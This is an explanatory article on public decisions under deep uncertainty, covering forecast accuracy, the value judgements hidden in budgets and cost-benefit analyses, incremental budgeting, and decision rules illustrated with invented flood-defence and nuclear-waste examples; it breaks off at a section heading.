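# Deciding under deep uncertainty: long-term public commitments, the values in budgets, and what can be delegated to machines

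## What is deep uncertainty, and where do values enter a policy decision?

Decision making under deep uncertainty is a field of policy analysis for choices whose effects nobody can forecast with confidence. Typical subjects are flood defences, water supply, energy systems and climate policy. Governments pay for these now, and people live with the results for decades, in some cases for longer than any government has lasted. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed one of the field's main methods around 2000, and the field has had its own professional society since December 2015. Deep uncertainty is broader than uncertainty in the everyday sense, because it includes disagreement about what is worth having as well as ignorance of what will happen. The older distinction between risk and uncertainty helps explain why the term covers both.

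### Known odds and unknown odds

The American economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind that they cannot. He described three ways of arriving at a probability. A gambler can calculate the chance of a six from the shape of the die. An insurer cannot calculate the chance that a house will burn down, but can count the fires among thousands of similar houses and pool them into a predictable yearly cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory cannot calculate his chance of success either, and too few businesses have been in his exact position for him to count or pool similar cases. He makes an estimate, and he probably has a feeling about how good it is, but he has no record to check either one against.

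The best-known version of the distinction between risk and uncertainty comes from the decision theorists Luce and Raiffa (1957), as described in Mogensen and Thorstad's *Tough enough?* (2022). Under certainty, each action leads to one known outcome. Under risk, each action has several possible outcomes, and the decision-maker knows the probability of each. Under uncertainty, the probabilities are completely unknown or have no meaning. John Maynard Keynes treated uncertainty as a matter of degree. In a passage quoted in *radical uncertainty*, an essay from the European finance forum SUERF, he said that roulette was not subject to uncertainty, life expectancy was slightly uncertain, and the weather was moderately uncertain.

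Knight also conceded that, for a single decision taken on its own, it makes no difference to a person's conduct whether the odds are measurable. The person turns an opinion into something like "six chances in ten" and acts on it as on any other odds. This is awkward for anyone applying his distinction to public decisions, because many long-term public commitments are single decisions. If the concession holds for them, a ministry could take its best guess and proceed.

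One reply is that a ministry, unlike one person, has to deal with different estimates from its engineers, its critics and the people who live near the building site, and no record of past cases shows whose is better. Another is that planners who know they lack the odds can plan differently. Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003), in *Defining Uncertainty*, borrow a comparison between two journeys. Captain Cook could chart his course around the globe years ahead, while Lewis and Clark were crossing a part of the American West that they couldn't map beforehand. They expected forks in the road but could not foresee where or when, so they had to leave room for choosing on the way. Decision rules, which are formal methods for choosing without odds, differ in how much weight they give a best guess.

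### Levels of uncertainty

Below complete knowledge, which nobody attains, Walker and colleagues distinguish four levels, each deeper than the one before.

Statistical uncertainty is uncertainty that statistics can describe adequately. It corresponds to Luce and Raiffa's "risk". A health department that has recorded the weight of every baby born in Washington, D.C. in a given year knows the spread of birth weights precisely, though it cannot predict any one baby's weight. The department is less sure of the spread for babies born twenty years later, because it may have shifted.

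With scenario uncertainty, analysts can describe a range of outcomes but do not understand the mechanisms well enough to attach probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad use the example of a 2000 study of climate taxes by Robalino and Lempert, who needed to know how strongly economic growth responds to the cost of energy. Earlier research gave only a range, from no response to a change of 0.1 per cent for each 1 per cent change in cost. Robalino and Lempert therefore compared policies across many combinations of such values.

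Recognised ignorance is a deeper level of uncertainty, at which analysts know that they do not understand the basic relationships and have little scientific basis even for writing scenarios. One example is solar radiation management, a proposed way of countering climate change by reducing the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. Steele and Stefánsson write in *Beyond Uncertainty* that even its proponents admit that nobody can yet predict what its use on a global scale would do. Research can remove some of this ignorance, but not all of it. It can also increase uncertainty for a while by revealing that a process is more complicated than anyone had thought.

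The last level is total ignorance, which Mogensen and Thorstad call total uncertainty. People at this level are unaware of their own ignorance. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, some of those involved thought imported coal was a workable alternative. Steele and Stefánsson point out that coal's effect on the climate played no part in the choice. Iceland arguably chose well, but without one of the best reasons for its choice. Scientists had already discovered the possibility of a human-made greenhouse effect in the nineteenth century, but the people deciding did not know about it.

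### Possibilities nobody has listed

Philosophers and economists call this last condition unawareness. Steele and Stefánsson define a person as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Unawareness therefore covers both the early industrialist who had no concept of a global greenhouse effect and the official who knows that rivers flood but forgets it when making a decision.

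Their main illustration comes from Australia in the 1920s, where the authorities released a moth to destroy prickly pear, an invasive cactus. In a simplified version, a conservationist is choosing between releasing the moth and continuing to uproot the cactus by hand. She considers two states of the world, one in which the moth eats the cactus and one in which it does not. Even if she weighs the odds of these two carefully, she may miss a third, in which the moth eats native plants instead. She may also miss an option, such as a targeted chemical. The real moth cleared the cactus, but some other predators imported to Australia turned out worse.

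Unknown odds and unlisted possibilities call for different kinds of care. A planner who lacks only the odds has a full list of possibilities and can check a plan against each one. If the list is incomplete, she cannot tell how much is missing, and more data about the listed possibilities may never reveal it. Mogensen and Thorstad find it plausible that unawareness belongs to the levels below scenario uncertainty, especially the lowest. People do learn which situations are likely to bring surprises, such as those involving a radical new technology, so planners can still expect to discover something without knowing what it will be.

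### Why values count as part of the uncertainty

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, gave the definition of deep uncertainty that RAND researchers still use with small changes of wording. It applies where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, any of the following:

1. how the main forces at work produce outcomes;
2. how likely the different values of the uncertain quantities are;
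3. how desirable the different outcomes would be.

Any one of these conditions is enough to make a decision deeply uncertain, and the parties can meet it by disagreeing, even if they aren't ignorant of anything. Suppose everyone concerned with a proposed dam accepts the same forecast of how many homes will get electricity and how many farms will be flooded. If the farmers and the city value that outcome differently, the decision is still deeply uncertain under the third part of the definition, even though nobody doubts the forecast. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a current summary of the approach, keeps this third part and describes it in terms of how to "weigh and value" outcomes.

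Not every definition of deep uncertainty includes values. A 2013 encyclopedia entry that Mogensen and Thorstad quote defines it as being unable to rank possibilities by likelihood, or knowing only that one does not know, and leaves values out. Walker and colleagues recognise that policymakers may be unsure how to value outcomes, but their levels of uncertainty cover only what the modellers are unsure about. The narrower usage has some merit. A farmer who would not give up the valley for any amount of electricity is not uncertain about anything, and calling his disagreement "uncertainty" may suggest that more research will resolve it.

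For public commitments, the wider definition is still more useful. To rank options, an analyst needs a forecast and a way to value the outcomes in it. Parties who reject the valuation have no more reason to accept the ranking than if they had rejected the forecast. Even when an analysis doesn't mention values, someone has chosen the figures that represent them.

In 1973 the planning theorists Rittel and Webber described "wicked problems", in which people with conflicting values cannot agree on what the problem is, let alone how to solve it. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*, an article on water planning, treats decisions under deep uncertainty as one type of wicked problem. On its account, the definition of the problem and the choice of solution depend on each other. A planner who describes a city's trouble as too little water will look for a reservoir, while one who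 describes it as too much use will look at prices, and an engineer who has already designed a reservoir may prefer the first description. Mistakes also have serious consequences, which can be hard or impossible to reverse and which close off later choices.

### Budgets, cost-benefit analyses and objective functions

Value judgments enter public decisions through a few ordinary instruments, including budgets. A budget divides a limited sum among purposes for a set period, usually a year. Money allocated to one purpose can't go to another, so whoever approves a budget puts some purposes ahead of others, even if they don't state a ranking.

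In a cost-benefit analysis, an analyst lists a policy's effects, puts a money figure on each, and subtracts the losses from the gains. The analyst can take the figures for concrete and wages from the market, but a death prevented or a river kept clean has no market price, so the analyst has to find a figure another way or leave the effect out.

An objective function is a formula that gives every option a single score, so that a person or a computer program can search for the option with the highest one. A town might score its bus timetables like this:

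score = passengers per day − 2 × average delay in minutes

Whoever chose the weight of 2 decided that an extra minute of average delay is as bad as losing two passengers. The formula also counts every passenger equally, so dropping a village with four regular riders barely lowers a timetable's score, even if those four have no other way to reach a doctor. The net benefit in a cost-benefit analysis is also an objective function, measured in money.

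### One decision: a repository for nuclear waste

Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for a very long time. Plutonium-239, one of its components, loses half its radioactivity in about 24,000 years. A common proposal is to seal the fuel in canisters and bury them several hundred metres down in stable rock. Such a project involves several levels of uncertainty. Engineers can measure in the laboratory how fast a canister corrodes and describe the results statistically. They can offer scenarios for how groundwater will move over tens of thousands of years, but they can say almost nothing about what people will be doing on the surface by then.

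Suppose a government must choose between a standard design and one with thicker barriers, which costs an extra $1,000 million. (All figures in this example are invented.) Analysts expect the thicker barriers to prevent 2 deaths from leaks in the first hundred years and 100 more over the following hundred thousand years. They value each death prevented at $10 million and count every person equally, whenever and wherever that person lives. The benefit is 102 × $10 million, or $1,020 million, which exceeds the extra cost by $20 million. The table changes one judgement at a time.

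| Judgement | Changed assumption | Deaths prevented | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting case) | – | 102 | +$20 million |
| Which effects count? | Subtract 3 extra deaths among construction workers | 99 | −$10 million |
| Over what period? | Only the first hundred years | 2 | −$980 million |
| For whom? | Only citizens, if half the later deaths would occur abroad | 52 | −$480 million |
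| At what price? | $5 million for each death prevented | 102 | −$490 million |
| How much evidence is enough? | Only the 20 later deaths that a second groundwater model also predicts | 22 | −$780 million |

The starting case is close to break-even so that the effect of each change is visible. Other changes would raise the result, such as using a price of $20 million or counting the farmland that a leak might spoil. Measuring the rock cannot determine which row is right.

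Analysts have to choose which effects to count before they can calculate anything. Walker and colleagues note that subjectivity enters a model as soon as its builders decide what to include, and that critics increasingly accuse expert groups of framing problems to suit the tools they already have. Deaths are fairly easy to enter in a table, but it is harder to enter the unease of the town that hosts the site or the freedom of later generations to decide for themselves. Lempert and colleagues put that freedom at the centre of long-term policy, which in their view should choose near-term actions that shape the options open to those generations. A sealed shaft protects people who have forgotten that the waste is there, while an open one lets later engineers repair or remove the canisters but has to be guarded. An analyst who gives this difference no figure has in effect valued it at zero.

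The analyst's choice of period and population determines whose deaths are counted. A hundred-year limit excludes nearly everyone who would benefit from the thicker barriers. A discount rate gives effects less weight the later they occur, so it excludes these people more gradually. Groundwater crosses borders, so the analyst also has to decide whether to count people on the other side. Even a total that includes everyone doesn't show who bears the burden. The people living near the repository may not be the ones who used the electricity, and may live centuries after them.

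In this example, shortening the period weakens the case for thicker barriers more than halving the price of a death prevented does. The price looks like the most openly moral figure in the calculation, but a debate about it alone would miss the larger judgement, which is the choice of period.

Value judgements are most easily mistaken for technical ones when people weigh evidence. If two groundwater models disagree, someone has to decide whether to believe the more alarming one, the less alarming one, or only what both predict. Requiring strong proof of a leak risk before adding barriers lowers the chance of paying for unnecessary ones but raises the chance of poisoning a well. Walker and colleagues write that any dispute over a possibly harmful activity raises the questions of how much certainty to demand, who should bear the burden of proof, and who should run the risk if the decision is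 wrong. The burden of proof matters because gaps in knowledge count against a site if the builder must prove it safe, but in its favour if objectors must prove it dangerous. Waiting for better evidence is also a choice, because the waste meanwhile stays in its present stores and the people who live nearby bear any danger.

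## How do governments commit to what they cannot foresee?

A government that builds a nuclear waste repository relies on forecasts that nobody now alive can check. Researchers have checked predictions of political events, public finances and the costs of large projects over periods of up to twenty-five years. The results are mixed and tend to get worse as the period gets longer. Governments still commit money, mostly by making small changes to last year's budget, which avoids a good deal of forecasting.

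### Twenty-five years of political forecasts

Most old long-range forecasts are of little use as evidence. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, points out that many are too vague to be judged right or wrong. Even a precise forecast may refer to a quantity that governments no longer measure reliably.

In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored a rare set of forecasts that avoids both problems. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected them from 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997, including both specialists in the subject and non-specialists. Each person estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible border changes and secessions. The last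 forecast period ended in 2022.

The researchers scored each forecast by the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers "50 per cent" scores 0.25.

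On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and non-specialists 0.057. Over 10 and 25 years, the specialists also clearly beat a simple rule of predicting no change anywhere, which is hard to do when change is rare. When specialists gave a country more than an even chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, against 45 per cent for non-specialists. On borders, expertise made no measurable difference (0.097 for specialists, 0.092 for non-specialists). Accuracy fell on both topics as forecasts looked further ahead, and errors grew about 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons.

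Tetlock and colleagues are frank about how little their results can show. They picked slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Only 4 of the 13 people in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were proliferation specialists, and they spent about a minute on each country. The probability scale had steps of 10 points, and 65 per cent of all answers were zero. The study is good evidence against the claim that nobody can ever forecast 25 years ahead, but a water company that wants to know rainfall, population and energy prices in 2050 can't infer much from it.

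Two other results matter more for public works. One is that most forecasters who saw some risk in the first five years raised their estimates for later periods by less than the arithmetic requires. If the years are independent, a danger with a 1 per cent chance each year has a 63 per cent chance of striking at least once in a century. A planner who raises estimates too little will underestimate the dangers to anything meant to stand for a hundred years.

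In 1997, specialists in nuclear proliferation put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within 25 years at 11 per cent on average, and the other forecasters put it at 18 per cent. No such attack came, so the specialists scored better. If one had come in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 (lower is better). A good record on ordinary events therefore doesn't show that an expert has the odds of a catastrophe right.

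Debate doesn't necessarily bring people's estimates closer together. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a strong forecasting record, discuss threats to humanity for four months. Both groups had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's estimates much. A decision that depended on these estimates would stay deeply uncertain even after a long debate.

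### Official projections

Even official budget forecasts, which draw on good data and long practice, can be far off. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget estimates for the US Congress, regularly reviews its own accuracy. CBO (2026) found that its June 2024 projections for the 2025 fiscal year had put revenue 6 per cent too low and spending 2 per cent too low. The two errors partly offset each other, leaving the projected deficit too high by 0.7 per cent of GDP. The projection for 2023 was much worse. It put the deficit $1.0 trillion too low, an error of 3.9 per cent of GDP, compared with an average of 1.1 per cent for the years 1985 to 2022.

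Those are errors over a year or so. CBO reviewed the projections it made from 1984 to 2023 and found that its longer-term debt projections were less accurate than its shorter-term ones and tended to be too high.

Forecasts go wrong partly because forecasters have to assume that policy will stay the same. The law requires CBO to project what will happen if current laws generally do not change. In January 2025 it projected revenue for that year, and in February the new administration began raising tariffs. CBO attributes about half of its revenue error to those increases. Better economics would not have prevented that part of the error, because CBO did not know what the government was about to do.

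CBO (2023) tested its spending projections only as far as their eleventh year, but its long-term outlook covers thirty years. American Action Forum's *CBO Projects Troubling Long-Term Budget Outlook* reports that federal debt on the current path would reach 120 per cent of GDP in 2036, 144 per cent in 2046 and 175 per cent in 2056. CBO's tested error record is therefore no direct guide to the accuracy of the 2056 figure.

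Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) looks further still, to fifty years. *2026 Fiscal risks and sustainability report* (Josephs and Miles, 2026) presents these long projections as illustrations of the scale of the pressures, not as forecasts. The OBR does test its forecasts over shorter periods, and one of its choices shows how hard it is to do this fairly. In evaluating the five-year forecast for 2024–25, its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) uses a scenario from July 2020 instead of the official forecast from March 2020, because the OBR made the March forecast before anyone understood the scale of Covid. That choice is reasonable for improving the OBR's models, but the March forecast is more useful for judging how far to trust a forecast on the day it appears.

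In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), the economist Charles Manski argued that official analysts report single figures where their evidence supports only a range. One of his main examples was the Congressional Budget Office's estimate in March 2010 that the pending health reform would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The estimate came without a range, although it depended on how employers, insurers and patients would respond to a law with no close precedent. Manski called this "conventional certitude", meaning that everyone in the process agrees to treat the number as if it were known. He proposed that the office publish ranges.

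A single figure is useful because Congress enforces its budget limits against it, and with a range each party could quote the end that suited it. That is a reason to agree on one number for bookkeeping, but it doesn't justify hiding the range from the people who vote. Some official forecasters do show the range. The OBR has used fan charts, which show a central forecast with bands of probability around it, since its first economic outlook in 2010, along with alternative scenarios.

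### What large projects cost and deliver

Official fiscal projections err in both directions, but estimates for large construction projects tend to err in one. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) compared the estimates governments had when they decided to build with the actual results for 2,062 public projects in 104 countries between 1927 and 2013. They had cost data for 1,603 projects and benefit data for 786, but both for only 327. "Cost" here means construction cost, and "benefit" usually means first-year use, such as the number of passengers on a new railway.

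In the table, a cost ratio of 1.40 means that projects cost 40 per cent more than planned, after adjusting for inflation. The last column divides the cost ratio by the benefit ratio to show roughly how far the planners overstated benefits per unit of cost.

| Type of project | Actual ÷ estimated cost (projects) | Actual ÷ estimated benefit (projects) | Implied overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 1.96 (243) | 0.89 (84) | 120% |
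| Bus rapid transit | 1.41 (6) | 0.42 (4) | 236% |
| Rail | 1.40 (264) | 0.66 (74) | 112% |
| Tunnels | 1.36 (48) | 0.81 (23) | 68% |
| Power plants | 1.36 (100) | 0.94 (23) | 45% |
| Buildings | 1.36 (24) | 0.99 (20) | 37% |
| Bridges | 1.32 (49) | 0.96 (26) | 38% |
| Roads | 1.24 (869) | 0.96 (532) | 29% |

For all eight project types, planners on average underestimated costs and overestimated benefits. Random errors would largely cancel out across many projects, but these did not. Flyvbjerg and Bester also found no improvement over time. They attribute the pattern to behavioural causes such as planners' optimism, but acknowledge that selection could produce some of it. If governments build the projects with the best estimates, they will build many whose estimates were too favourable by chance, even if every planner was honest.

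They conclude that conventional methods overstate the ratio of benefits to costs by roughly 50 to 200 per cent, and they call the resulting analysis worse than worthless. The table shows a smaller average overstatement, 29 per cent, for roads, which make up more than half of the projects with cost data.

A project can also be worth building even if planners overstated its benefits. Suppose they expect a railway to return £3 for every £1 spent. With average rail errors, it returns about £1.40, so it is still worth building. A railway with an expected return of £1.50 would return only about 70p. A government cannot tell from the ratios alone which kind it has built, and first-year passenger numbers and construction costs are weak evidence of how a line will perform in its fortieth year. But planners could use the data to adjust each new estimate in advance for the usual error in projects of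 its type.

A reserve large enough for the typical overrun would not cover the minority of projects that overrun by far more. *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a strategy+business review of a later book by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, reports that 18 per cent of information technology projects overran their budgets by more than half, and that the average overrun among those was 447 per cent.

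### Starting from last year

In *The Lack of a Budgetary Theory* (1940), the American political scientist V. O. Key asked on what basis a government should give money to activity A instead of activity B. He complained that writers on budgeting had described the procedures at length but had hardly touched this question. Economists' answer in principle was to shift money between activities until the last dollar did equal good in each. To use it, officials would have to forecast how much good each activity would do and measure the benefits of school lessons and harbour dredging on the same scale.

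In the textbook method of making policy, an official states the goals, lists every way of reaching them, predicts the results of each and picks the best. Charles Lindblom argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that nobody has the knowledge or the time to do this for complicated problems. He defended what administrators actually do, which is compare a handful of options that differ slightly from existing policy. They then need to predict only the difference a small change will make, and they can draw on the results of earlier small changes. If the change disappoints, they can correct it at the next step.

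Lindblom's method also lets people agree on a policy when they disagree about values. His example was the extension of old-age insurance in the 1950s. Liberals in Congress could vote for it because they wanted a stronger federal welfare programme, and conservatives because they wanted to weaken the unions' demands for private pensions. Lindblom conceded that administrators may overlook an excellent policy simply because no chain of small steps leads to it.

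Aaron Wildavsky, in *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964), described how the US federal government budgeted. Each agency had a "base", the funding that everyone expected to continue, so the yearly argument was about the increase rather than, for example, whether to have a weather service. Agencies asked for somewhat more than they expected to get, and congressional appropriations committees cut the requests.

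Otto Davis, M. A. H. Dempster and Wildavsky turned the description into equations in *A Theory of the Budgetary Process* (1966), using the records of 56 non-defence agencies from 1947 to 1963. The simplest version has two lines:

agency's request = b × last year's appropriation + a random term

this year's appropriation = a × agency's request + a random term

With invented values of 1.10 for b and 0.95 for a, an agency that received $100 million last year asks for $110 million, and Congress grants $104.5 million. If this pattern continues, the agency's budget doubles in about sixteen years, though each yearly increase looks minor. Neither equation includes a term for need, so a new disease or an empty reservoir can affect the budget only through the random term or a change in a or b.

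Equations of this kind fitted most of the agencies closely. The fit is less impressive than it looks, because an agency that is large this year is nearly always large next year, however erratically it grows. Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky also found years in which the multipliers shifted.

Later researchers therefore studied changes in spending instead of totals. In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009), Bryan Jones, Frank Baumgartner and colleagues pooled yearly percentage changes from several Western democracies. If many small, independent influences drove budgets, these changes would form a bell curve. The researchers found many more tiny changes and many more enormous ones than a bell curve predicts, in both presidential and parliamentary systems. They attribute this pattern to politicians' limited attention and to the number of hurdles a decision must clear. Politicians can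 deal with only a few subjects at once, so spending on the rest changes little while problems build up, until one becomes pressing enough to reach the agenda and gets a large correction.

Wildavsky's account therefore fits the typical year but not the rare years in which a budget changes most. These large changes also count against Lindblom's defence, since officials who promptly corrected errors in small steps would need large ones less often. They don't refute him, because some of them were responses to sudden events such as wars, which earlier small adjustments could not have absorbed.

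### The attempt to budget by objectives

The US government once tried to answer Key's question directly. Robert McNamara introduced the planning-programming-budgeting system at the Defense Department in 1961, and in 1965 President Johnson ordered most civilian agencies to adopt it. Agencies had to group their spending by purpose, state their objectives, compare the costs and benefits of different ways of meeting them, and project the costs several years ahead. They were supposed to base their annual budgets on this work. In 1971 the Nixon administration stopped requiring civilian agencies to use the system.

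Allen Schick, in *A Death in the Bureaucracy* (1973), argued that the system never became part of the routines officials used to prepare a budget. Congress kept voting money by agency and by item, so agencies wrote the new documents and then prepared the budget as before. They also had too few trained analysts and little time. In a 1969 article, Wildavsky argued that the problem was more basic. Nobody knew how to do what the system demanded, he wrote, because it called for objectives that agencies could not agree on and predictions they could not make.

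The contrast with the Defense Department, which kept a version of the system, supports both explanations. McNamara had authority over the whole department and a staff of analysts who could compare a missile with a bomber as two ways of hitting the same target. A clinic and a national park have no such shared purpose. Analysts could work out what each would cost and perhaps what it would achieve, but someone still had to say how much of one was worth how much of the other. Ordinary budgeting also settles that question, but nobody has to state the answer. What the resulting figures reveal about a government's values is a separate problem.

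### How long a choice lasts

Lindblom's argument assumes that the next step can undo the last one. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *How long do policy changes matter*, tested how often that happens by studying more than 800 state policies that American voters had narrowly approved or rejected since 1900. The study compares the policies that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed, a method called regression discontinuity design. Which side wins a vote close to 50 per cent is almost a matter of luck, so any large difference between the two groups decades later is probably an effect of the vote itself. A comparison of all policies that passed with all that failed would mislead, because popular policies are more likely both to pass and to survive.

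Passing a referendum raised the chance that a policy was in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. If, for illustration, 30 of 100 policies that barely failed were law a century later because someone revived them, more than 70 of 100 that barely passed would be law then. Freitas-Groff reports similar persistence in congressional legislation and in referendums abroad. Policies that affected more people directly, or that drew more news coverage before the election, persisted less.

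The hundred-year figure can be based only on votes from the first decades of the period, and close votes do not represent all policies. For proposals with support above 55 per cent, the effect after a century is about a quarter smaller, since these would be more likely to pass eventually anyway. Losing sides also try again. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) found in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* that municipalities where a land conservation measure barely failed went on to hold about 0.5 more such referendums than those where one barely passed. Even so, a few hundred votes often determined which laws later generations lived under.

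A lasting policy may be a sound one, but because policies persist, a government cannot count on its successors to review its decisions, especially on subjects that few people watch.

### When small steps are safe

In 1964, the political scientist Yehezkel Dror replied to Lindblom that small steps make sense only when existing policy is broadly satisfactory and neither the problem nor the means of dealing with it is changing fast. It also follows from Lindblom's own reasoning that errors must be reversible and must show up soon enough for someone to connect them with their cause.

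A bus timetable meets all of these conditions. If a new one leaves passengers stranded, they complain within days and the town can restore the old one. In such cases, trying a change is usually better than studying it at length.

Public debt meets them less well, because each year's borrowing adds little and the trouble arrives much later. In the OBR's 2026 baseline, as quoted in Newsquawk's *UK OBR long-term fiscal risk/sustainability report*, government spending excluding interest rises from 40 per cent of GDP at the start of the 2030s to 49 per cent by the mid-2070s, and debt starts rising steeply in the 2040s. The OBR expects that acting early would probably require a smaller adjustment than waiting, but no single budget forces anyone to act. The case for acting early also depends on fifty-year projections that the OBR declines to call forecasts, so anyone who wants to wait can fairly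 cite that uncertainty.

Irreversible harms are even harder to deal with, and the size of a step is a poor guide to whether it can be reversed. Australia's release of a moth to control the prickly pear was cheap, but nobody could undo it because moths breed and spread. If it had gone wrong, people would have found out too late to stop it. A billion-pound flood barrier may be easier to reverse if engineers can build it in stages and stop partway.

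A planner who gives up small steps for large ones must rely on bigger forecasts, which tend to err in the project's favour, as Flyvbjerg and Bester's table shows. Adaptive plans, which fix the first steps and set out in advance what will trigger the next, are meant to let planners still correct course without waiting for harm to appear.

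## Which option should be chosen when the probabilities are unknown?

An adaptive plan still needs a first step, and someone has to choose it before anyone knows which forecast is right. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this choice. The rules can lead to different choices even when everyone accepts the same figures, because they treat missing knowledge differently.

Suppose a coastal town is choosing among three flood defences: a large barrier, a low wall, and a wall with foundations strong enough for engineers to raise it later. The table shows the total cost of each in £ million, including flood damage, if the sea rises slowly, moderately or quickly. The figures are invented, and the last four columns are calculated from the first three.

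| Option | Slow | Middle | Fast | Expected cost at odds of 70/25/5 | Average at equal odds | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large barrier | 100 | 100 | 120 | 101 | 106.7 | 120 | 70 |
| Low wall | 30 | 90 | 300 | 58.5 | 140 | 300 | 180 |
| Expandable wall | 45 | 95 | 150 | 62.75 | 96.7 | 150 | 30 |

One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. Manski (2026) notes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that decision theorists agree nobody should choose a dominated option. This rule doesn't help the town choose, because none of its three options dominates another. The expandable wall is not the cheapest option in any of the three futures, so a town that trusted a single forecast would never build it. But neither of the other options beats it in all three.

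### Acting on one set of odds

The standard rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost, which is the average of its costs weighted by their probabilities:

expected cost = sum over all futures of (probability of the future × cost in that future)

If the town's advisers put the odds at 70 per cent for slow rise, 25 per cent for middle and 5 per cent for fast, the low wall has the lowest expected cost, at £58.5 million. The philosopher John Broome, whom Mogensen and Thorstad quote, recommends choosing by expected value in climate policy even where the evidence does not settle the probabilities. He thinks policymakers should estimate the odds as well as they can and keep to this rule because the theory behind it is so well founded.

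The difficulty is that the choice can depend on small differences between guesses. If middle rise stays at 25 per cent and p is the probability of fast rise (0.05 for 5 per cent), the expected costs are:

low wall = 45 + 270p

expandable wall = 57.5 + 105p

large barrier = 100 + 20p

The expandable wall becomes the cheapest option once p passes about 7.6 per cent, and the barrier once p passes 50 per cent. Few experts could defend a guess of 5 per cent against a colleague who preferred 10, and the two guesses favour different walls. But near 7.6 per cent the two walls have almost the same expected cost, and even at 10 per cent the low wall's is only £4 million higher. A badly wrong guess can cost far more. At 40 per cent, the low wall has an expected cost of £153 million and the expandable wall £99.5 million.

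A town with no idea of the odds might treat all three futures as equally likely, a rule that goes back to the French mathematician Laplace:

average cost = sum of the costs in all futures ÷ number of futures

The expandable wall is then cheapest, but the answer depends on how the analyst divides up the future. Suppose she replaces "fast rise" with three separate futures, one for each ice sheet that might cause it, and the costs stay the same. Fast rise now has a probability of three in five, and the barrier becomes cheaper than the expandable wall, at £112 million compared with £118 million, although nothing about the sea has changed. The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim (2010) objects to the rule on related grounds. He argues that equal odds are a definite claim about likelihood, so people who use them to express ignorance are assuming more than they know.

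### Acting without odds

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a rule in the 1940s that needs no probabilities. The decision-maker looks up the worst result of each option and picks the option whose worst result is least bad:

choose the option with the lowest value of: maximum over all futures of cost(option, future)

A town using this rule builds the barrier because it costs at most £120 million in any listed future. It would do so even if it knew that fast rise had a one-in-a-million chance, and would then almost certainly pay more than it needed to. The choice also depends on which disasters are listed. Suppose an analyst adds a future in which the sea overtops everything, at a cost of £620 million with the barrier, £600 million with the low wall and £610 million with the expandable one. The town would now choose the low wall, because its worst-case cost is the lowest. Ben-Haim (2012),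 in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, accepts worst-case analysis where analysts can identify a meaningful worst case. When they understand a process poorly, he argues, they may be unable to tell an extreme outcome from an impossible one.

In 1951 Leonard Savage, another statistician, suggested comparing each option with the best that the town could have done in the same future:

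regret(option, future) = cost(option, future) − lowest cost of any option in that future

The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. In millions of pounds, the barrier's regrets are 70, 10 and 0; the low wall's are 0, 0 and 180; and the expandable wall's are 15, 5 and 30. The rule therefore selects the expandable wall, whose largest regret is £30 million. RAND's researchers favour measuring regret partly because officials want choices that will not look foolish in hindsight.

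Regret has its own drawback, because an option's regret depends on which other options are on the list. Suppose a fourth scheme costs £200 million in the slow and middle futures but only £60 million in the fast one, because the national government refunds most of the bill if the sea rises fast. Its largest regret is £170 million, so the town would not choose it. But adding it to the list lowers the best achievable cost under fast rise to £60 million. The expandable wall's largest regret then rises to £90 million while the barrier's is £70 million, so the town would switch to the barrier.

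### Using a range of odds

A planner who lacks exact odds may still have a rough range. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a set of bets that shows how people treat rough odds differently from known ones. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, some black and some yellow, in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single estimate of the number of black balls fits both preferences, since the first implies fewer than 30 and the second more than 30. These people seem to be avoiding the bets with unknown odds.

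The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this caution a formal rule in 1989. The decision-maker keeps a set of probability distributions instead of one, and judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it:

choose the option with the lowest value of: maximum over all distributions in the set of expected cost

If the advisers agree only that p lies between 2 and 15 per cent, the highest expected cost is £103 million for the barrier, £85.5 million for the low wall and £73.25 million for the expandable wall, so the town builds the expandable wall. The rule is the same as minimising expected cost when the set contains only one distribution, and the same as Wald's rule when it contains every possible distribution.

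Mogensen and Thorstad object that the rule gives extreme distributions too much weight. Two tax policies might do equally well if markets work perfectly and equally badly if they fail completely, but one might do much better in between. The rule would rank them equally because it compares them only by how each does under its worst distribution.

### How wrong can the estimate be?

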